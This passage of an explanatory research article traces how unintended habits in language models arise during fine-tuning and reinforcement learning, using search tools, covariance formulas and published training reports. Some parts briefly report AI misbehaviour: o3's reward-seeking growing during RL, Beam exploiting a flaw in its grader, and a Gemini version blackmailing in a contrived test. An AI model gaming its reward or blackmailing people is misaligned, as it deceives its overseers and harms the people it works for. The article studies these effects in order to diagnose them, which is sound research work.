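A feature's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it. If a feature appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 70, its weight is 160, and SURF will draw it twice as often as a feature that appears once with a score of 80. Typically, 15 searches run in parallel, and each tries 360 prompts per round for up to 20 rounds, for a total of up to 108,000 prompts.

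In a search for responses that contradict the user without good reason, 9% of Opus 4.5's final outputs violated the rubric, compared with 52% for Haiku 4.5 and 85% for Tulu 3. These figures measure how well the search succeeded and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see the problem.

The failures were mostly repeatable. When Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate usually stayed in the tens of percent. Some failures still depended on small changes in wording. Haiku 4.5 rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings triggered the rejection.

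### Matching a behaviour to data with TURF

Murray and colleagues' second program, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a failure. They used it on Tulu 3 because the Allen Institute has released all of that model's training data, including about 940,000 SFT examples.

One of the failures SURF found in Tulu 3 was that it sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. To prepare for tracing, a language model had written ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF had sorted the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. The tracing itself has four steps:

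1. One model describes the faulty response without seeing the rubric, and a second picks out the descriptions that best explain the failure. In this case, the key description was that the response "provides extensive code examples".
2. TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among those training examples.
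4. It compares the counts for the features of the faulty prompt, and reports the feature with the highest count as the trigger.

The first model works without the rubric because a single model that was given everything tended to produce useless explanations, such as saying that the response didn't follow instructions.

TURF reported that highly formal and elaborate vocabulary triggered the unrequested code, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. A word search supports this, since "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tulu 3's data and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

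The count alone would be weaker evidence, because TURF does not adjust it for how common a feature is. If 80% of all the training prompts used formal language, a count of about 800 would be unremarkable. A good match can also have a low count. Tulu 3 sometimes claims that the Allen Institute made other companies' models, and TURF traced this to prompts about who created an AI model. The count for this feature was only 212, because just 220 training prompts concern the model's identity.

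### Checking the match by retraining

TURF finds correlations, so showing a cause requires retraining the model on changed data. Murray and colleagues ran such a test for two behaviours but did not report one for the unrequested code.

The first was denying true facts. Tulu 3's data include about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these, less than 0.03% of the SFT data, deny false claims about inventions, such as by saying that James Watt did not invent the airplane. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

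The researchers varied the number of these denials in the training data, and also the number of added examples that correctly answer questions about real inventions. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. Leaving out the other pushback examples also lowered the rate of false denials, which suggests that the habit came partly from a combination of datasets.

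The second habit was ending answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training responses to such problems. Models trained on the same kind of data without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

These tests are good evidence about SFT, but none of them repeated the full RL stage. Additional context can also weaken the habits they studied. Tulu 3 denied true inventions less often when any other conversation came before the question, even one with more examples of denials. Anthropic's published system prompts reduced the failures that SURF found in Claude models. A search without the usual system prompt can therefore make a habit look more common than it is in the product.

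### What RL did to Tulu 3's accidental habits

One of the habits was a form of tool hallucination. A mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of Tulu 3's SFT data often uses LaTeX, a notation for writing formulas, in its prompts, and 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tulu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to make up the code's output.

When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model's invented use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the results it made up were often wrong. SFT had created this behaviour, and it persisted through RLVR on mathematics even though that training rewards correct answers. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, RL made invented tool use much more common.

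Murray and colleagues also measured three other habits after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). One was giving very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers could not find a simple way to predict whether a habit would strengthen or weaken.

TURF is not designed for habits that begin in RL, because the model writes its own rollouts and may have no example to imitate. The closest equivalent is to search saved rollouts and their scores, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit.

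### Covariance between a trait and its reward

Predicting what RL will do to a habit requires at least two numbers: how often the model shows the habit, and how much better or worse those answers score. Let p be the share of answers with the trait and Δ the difference between the average score of answers with it and those without it. The covariance, which measures how far the trait and the score rise together, is

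covariance = p(1 − p)Δ

The covariance is another way of writing the counting rule, as the first section's example of eight answers shows. Three of the four answers with the stock phrase were correct, and one of the four without it was, so Δ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplying this by the eight answers gives 1, the net push under Dr. GRPO, and dividing that result by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 2, the push under GRPO.

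The formula also shows why a rare habit spreads slowly at first. If only 1% of answers contain the phrase and Δ is still 0.5, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.005, which is about 1/25 of its value when half of the answers contain the phrase. With eight answers per group, 92% of groups would not contain the phrase and so could not directly affect how often it appears.

A nearly universal habit is also hard to remove by RL, because the model produces so few answers without it for GRPO to compare. If 99% of answers contain the habit and the trainers introduce a penalty of 0.5 for it, the covariance between the habit and the reward is only about −0.005.

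Population genetics uses a similar equation for the spread of a gene:

change in p = s × p(1 − p)Δ

Here s sets the speed. An equivalent way to picture the process is that each step multiplies the trait's odds, p / (1 − p), by a roughly constant factor. Suppose that factor is 1.05:

| Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45 |
| 1% | 94 |
| 0.1% | 142 |
| 0.01% | 189 |

A trait that starts at 1% reaches only 9% halfway through its 94 steps, so a growing trait can look harmless in an early check.

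Neural network training may not follow this curve. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls the trait, an ordinary gradient update changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)²Δ. A trait at 1% then spreads about 640 times more slowly than one at 50%, compared with 25 times more slowly on the curve. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a rare success spread faster, and updates for other behaviours can also move the trait. The curve is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its exact timing.

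### Separating the pressures on a trait

A total covariance doesn't identify which part of the reward is responsible. Fortunately, covariances add up, so if the score is a sum of several rewards, each contributes its own part. Suppose that half of a model's answers mention goblins. These answers are correct as often as the others, but score 0.4 higher for style and lose 0.1 for being longer:

| Part of the score | Δ | Covariance |
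|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Style | +0.4 | +0.100 |
| Length penalty | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Total | +0.3 | +0.075 |

In this example, the style reward causes the growth and the length penalty slows it slightly. A developer could change the style reward and leave the other two alone.

A trait can also correlate with high scores only because it is common on easy tasks. The same problem arises in evolution, where a trait may be common in successful groups without helping individuals within them. The Price equation, named after George Price, divides the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), a study of how communities adapt their use of resources, further divides selection into two parts:

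selection = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

For RL, each task can serve as a group. Suppose a model's answers to casual questions all score 0.9 and 75% of them mention goblins, while its answers to technical questions all score 0.5 and 25% of them mention goblins. If the two kinds of question are equally common, answers with goblins score 0.8 on average and the rest score 0.6. The overall covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, but all of it comes from the difference between tasks, because goblins make no difference to the score within each task.

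GRPO would therefore not reinforce goblins in this case. An audit that pooled all the answers would wrongly attribute the goblins to the reward. OpenAI avoided this mistake in its goblin audit.

The transmission term of the Price equation covers changes that selection does not explain, such as differences between parents and their offspring. The rough counterpart in RL is change that spreads through shared weights. If training rewards a trait, or something similar, on one task, the trait can become more common on another task where it earns no reward.

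In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to identify and measure the pressures that make some traits more common during RL training. The researchers also tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

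Apollo Research argues that current discussion of how traits spread relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give researchers a common way to compare and test those arguments. In the o3 case, training copies of the model on opposite beliefs showed that its reward-seeking grew during RL, but researchers could only argue about why. If they could measure which pressures had made it grow, they could change the responsible part of the training instead of trying to suppress the behaviour afterwards.

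### Forecasting from the SFT checkpoint

The covariance formula also suggests that a behaviour's frequency after SFT and its advantage under the reward should indicate, before RL starts, whether RL will amplify or suppress it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training decisions and results that help in judging how well such forecasts could work. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, with about 501 billion parameters, and its post-training generated over 100 million rollouts, a scale at which it would be valuable to know in advance which behaviours will grow.

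Reflection AI's work on declining to answer shows why a behaviour's starting frequency matters. The company wanted Beam to say when it did not know a fact, but the model rarely did so before RL. Reflection AI therefore first ran SFT on examples in which two thirds of the answers were abstentions. The examples came from an earlier version of Beam that had already been trained on this kind of task with RL. The company was deliberately using one model's rollouts as SFT data for the next, the same loop that may have spread goblins.

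During RL, a correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time when it answers, abstaining has a Δ of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the model abstains in 1% of attempts, the covariance between abstaining and reward is 0.003. If SFT first raises the abstention rate to 30%, the covariance is 0.063, about 21 times as large.

On a question that the model gets right 80% of the time, Δ is −0.3, so training discourages abstention. A forecast based on the average Δ over both questions would predict no change, although the model should learn to abstain less on this question and more on the other. A forecast must therefore average only over sufficiently similar tasks.

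The training worked largely as intended. Before RL, Beam gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions it declined at low effort. After RL, the figure was 12%. Accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. These results support the idea that SFT can supply a behaviour for RL to select, but they cover only one behaviour, which the trainers had planned to reinforce.

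Other results in the report show how a forecast from the SFT checkpoint could go wrong. Reflection AI rewrote some of the reasoning in its SFT data to be more concise and less repetitive. This made no difference to the model's starting score for conversation, but the score rose much faster under the same RL recipe. A forecast based on the starting score alone would miss this difference, though one that measured the right traits might capture it.

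A trait's advantage can also change during development. Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks and found that, as the model improved, people went from caring most about whether an answer covered everything relevant to caring more about whether it stayed focused. A habit of adding extra detail might therefore score well at first and badly later, which would make a Δ measured after SFT out of date.

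Models can also change a trait's advantage by finding flaws in the grader. In an early version of the abstention training, the reward also depended on how confident an answer sounded. The judge inferred confidence from wording, Beam learned to exploit this, and Reflection AI switched to the simpler three-way reward. Anyone making a forecast before Beam found this exploit would have had no reason to include it.

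Any forecasting method should beat simple alternatives, such as predicting that every behaviour will stay at its SFT rate or that all behaviours the reward favours will grow equally fast. Researchers should also make their predictions before the RL run, because otherwise they may choose the traits and measurements that happen to fit the results.

### Habits that spread beyond the rewarded tasks

The covariance formula describes the direct pressure on a trait in the training tasks, but not how far the trait will spread to other tasks. For example, OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common under other prompts. A calculation for those other prompts alone would have shown no pressure from that reward.

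Reflection AI had a similar problem with its model Beam. Some of Beam's tool-use training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. The company reduced the problem by adding penalties for unnecessary content and for asking for clarification instead of answering. The growth of question-asking in the original tasks was predictable because it had a clear advantage there, but its spread to ordinary conversations was harder to foresee.

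The blogger megasilverfist ran a contest to see how well people could predict this kind of spread (*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, 2026). A research group had used SFT to strengthen or weaken each of 24 tendencies in turn, then measured how all 24 changed. Entrants predicted some of these results without seeing the data. Their score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted changes are in the right order and about 0 if the predictions are no better than random.

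The highest possible score was 0.85. The best outside entry scored 0.36 if blank predictions were ignored and 0.28 if they counted as predictions of no change. When blanks counted as no change, the best entry overall was a hypothesis based on human psychology, which scored 0.30. Predictors evidently know something about how tendencies spread, but not nearly enough to make reliable predictions. The experiment used SFT, and the effects of RL could be easier or harder to predict.

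### Traits that survive the removal of suspect data

TURF looks for training responses that resemble the faulty one, so it can miss the cause when a model picks up a trait from examples that do not visibly contain it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports such cases from work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team studied three traits in a version of Gemini that had been through SFT but not RL: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

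The researchers found small sets of prompts that seemed to cause the date confusion and blackmail. Having a different teacher model write the responses to those prompts removed both behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not. This is probably because other examples from the original teacher carried the same traits, and the new teacher's responses counteracted them.

This makes the results of the test that Murray and colleagues used harder to interpret. If a habit disappears when developers delete some data, those data were probably part of the cause, but they may also have contributed to a habit that remains, because the other data may be enough to produce it. Replacing the responses as well as deleting them is a better test. Even then, Engels and Nanda could not identify the exact examples or features that carried the traits.

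The two studies may differ because they examined different kinds of habit. A stock phrase or a denial of an invention depends on a narrow set of examples with a recognisable form, whereas a general trait of the teacher may be faintly present in almost everything it writes. Changing the teacher had less effect on negative emotion. Engels and Nanda suggest that this may be because their prompts said too little about how the model should behave emotionally.

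A habit can begin in one model's RL and pass to later models through SFT. An analysis of a later model's RL run would then show the habit already present at the start. Beam's release version, for example, is a student of two separately trained models, one for agentic tasks and one for conversation. Explaining a habit in such a model may require examining the rewards used to train its teachers.

### Unmeasured traits and private data

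Every method here depends on someone choosing what to look for. SURF needs a rubric, and computing a covariance requires a way to recognise the trait in each answer. OpenAI's first count of goblins depended on one researcher noticing the word. The new meanings o3 gave to ordinary words are even harder to recognise automatically.

A broad rubric can help SURF find unexpected faults. "Unwarranted contradiction of the user" was enough for it to find a fault in simple addition that few people would have thought to test. But the search also depends on its list of prompt features, which Murray and colleagues took from Tulu 3's SFT data and used for every model. If another developer's data have an accidental pattern involving a feature missing from the list, SURF may never try that feature.

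Outsiders can usually find a behaviour, but they usually can't trace its cause or predict its growth. TURF needs the training data, an audit like OpenAI's needs saved rollouts and their scores, and a forecast needs the SFT checkpoint and the reward. Murray and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 on a grid of small sums and found that it rejected most of them, with exceptions where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Without Anthropic's training data, these results don't show which examples or rewards taught the model to do this.
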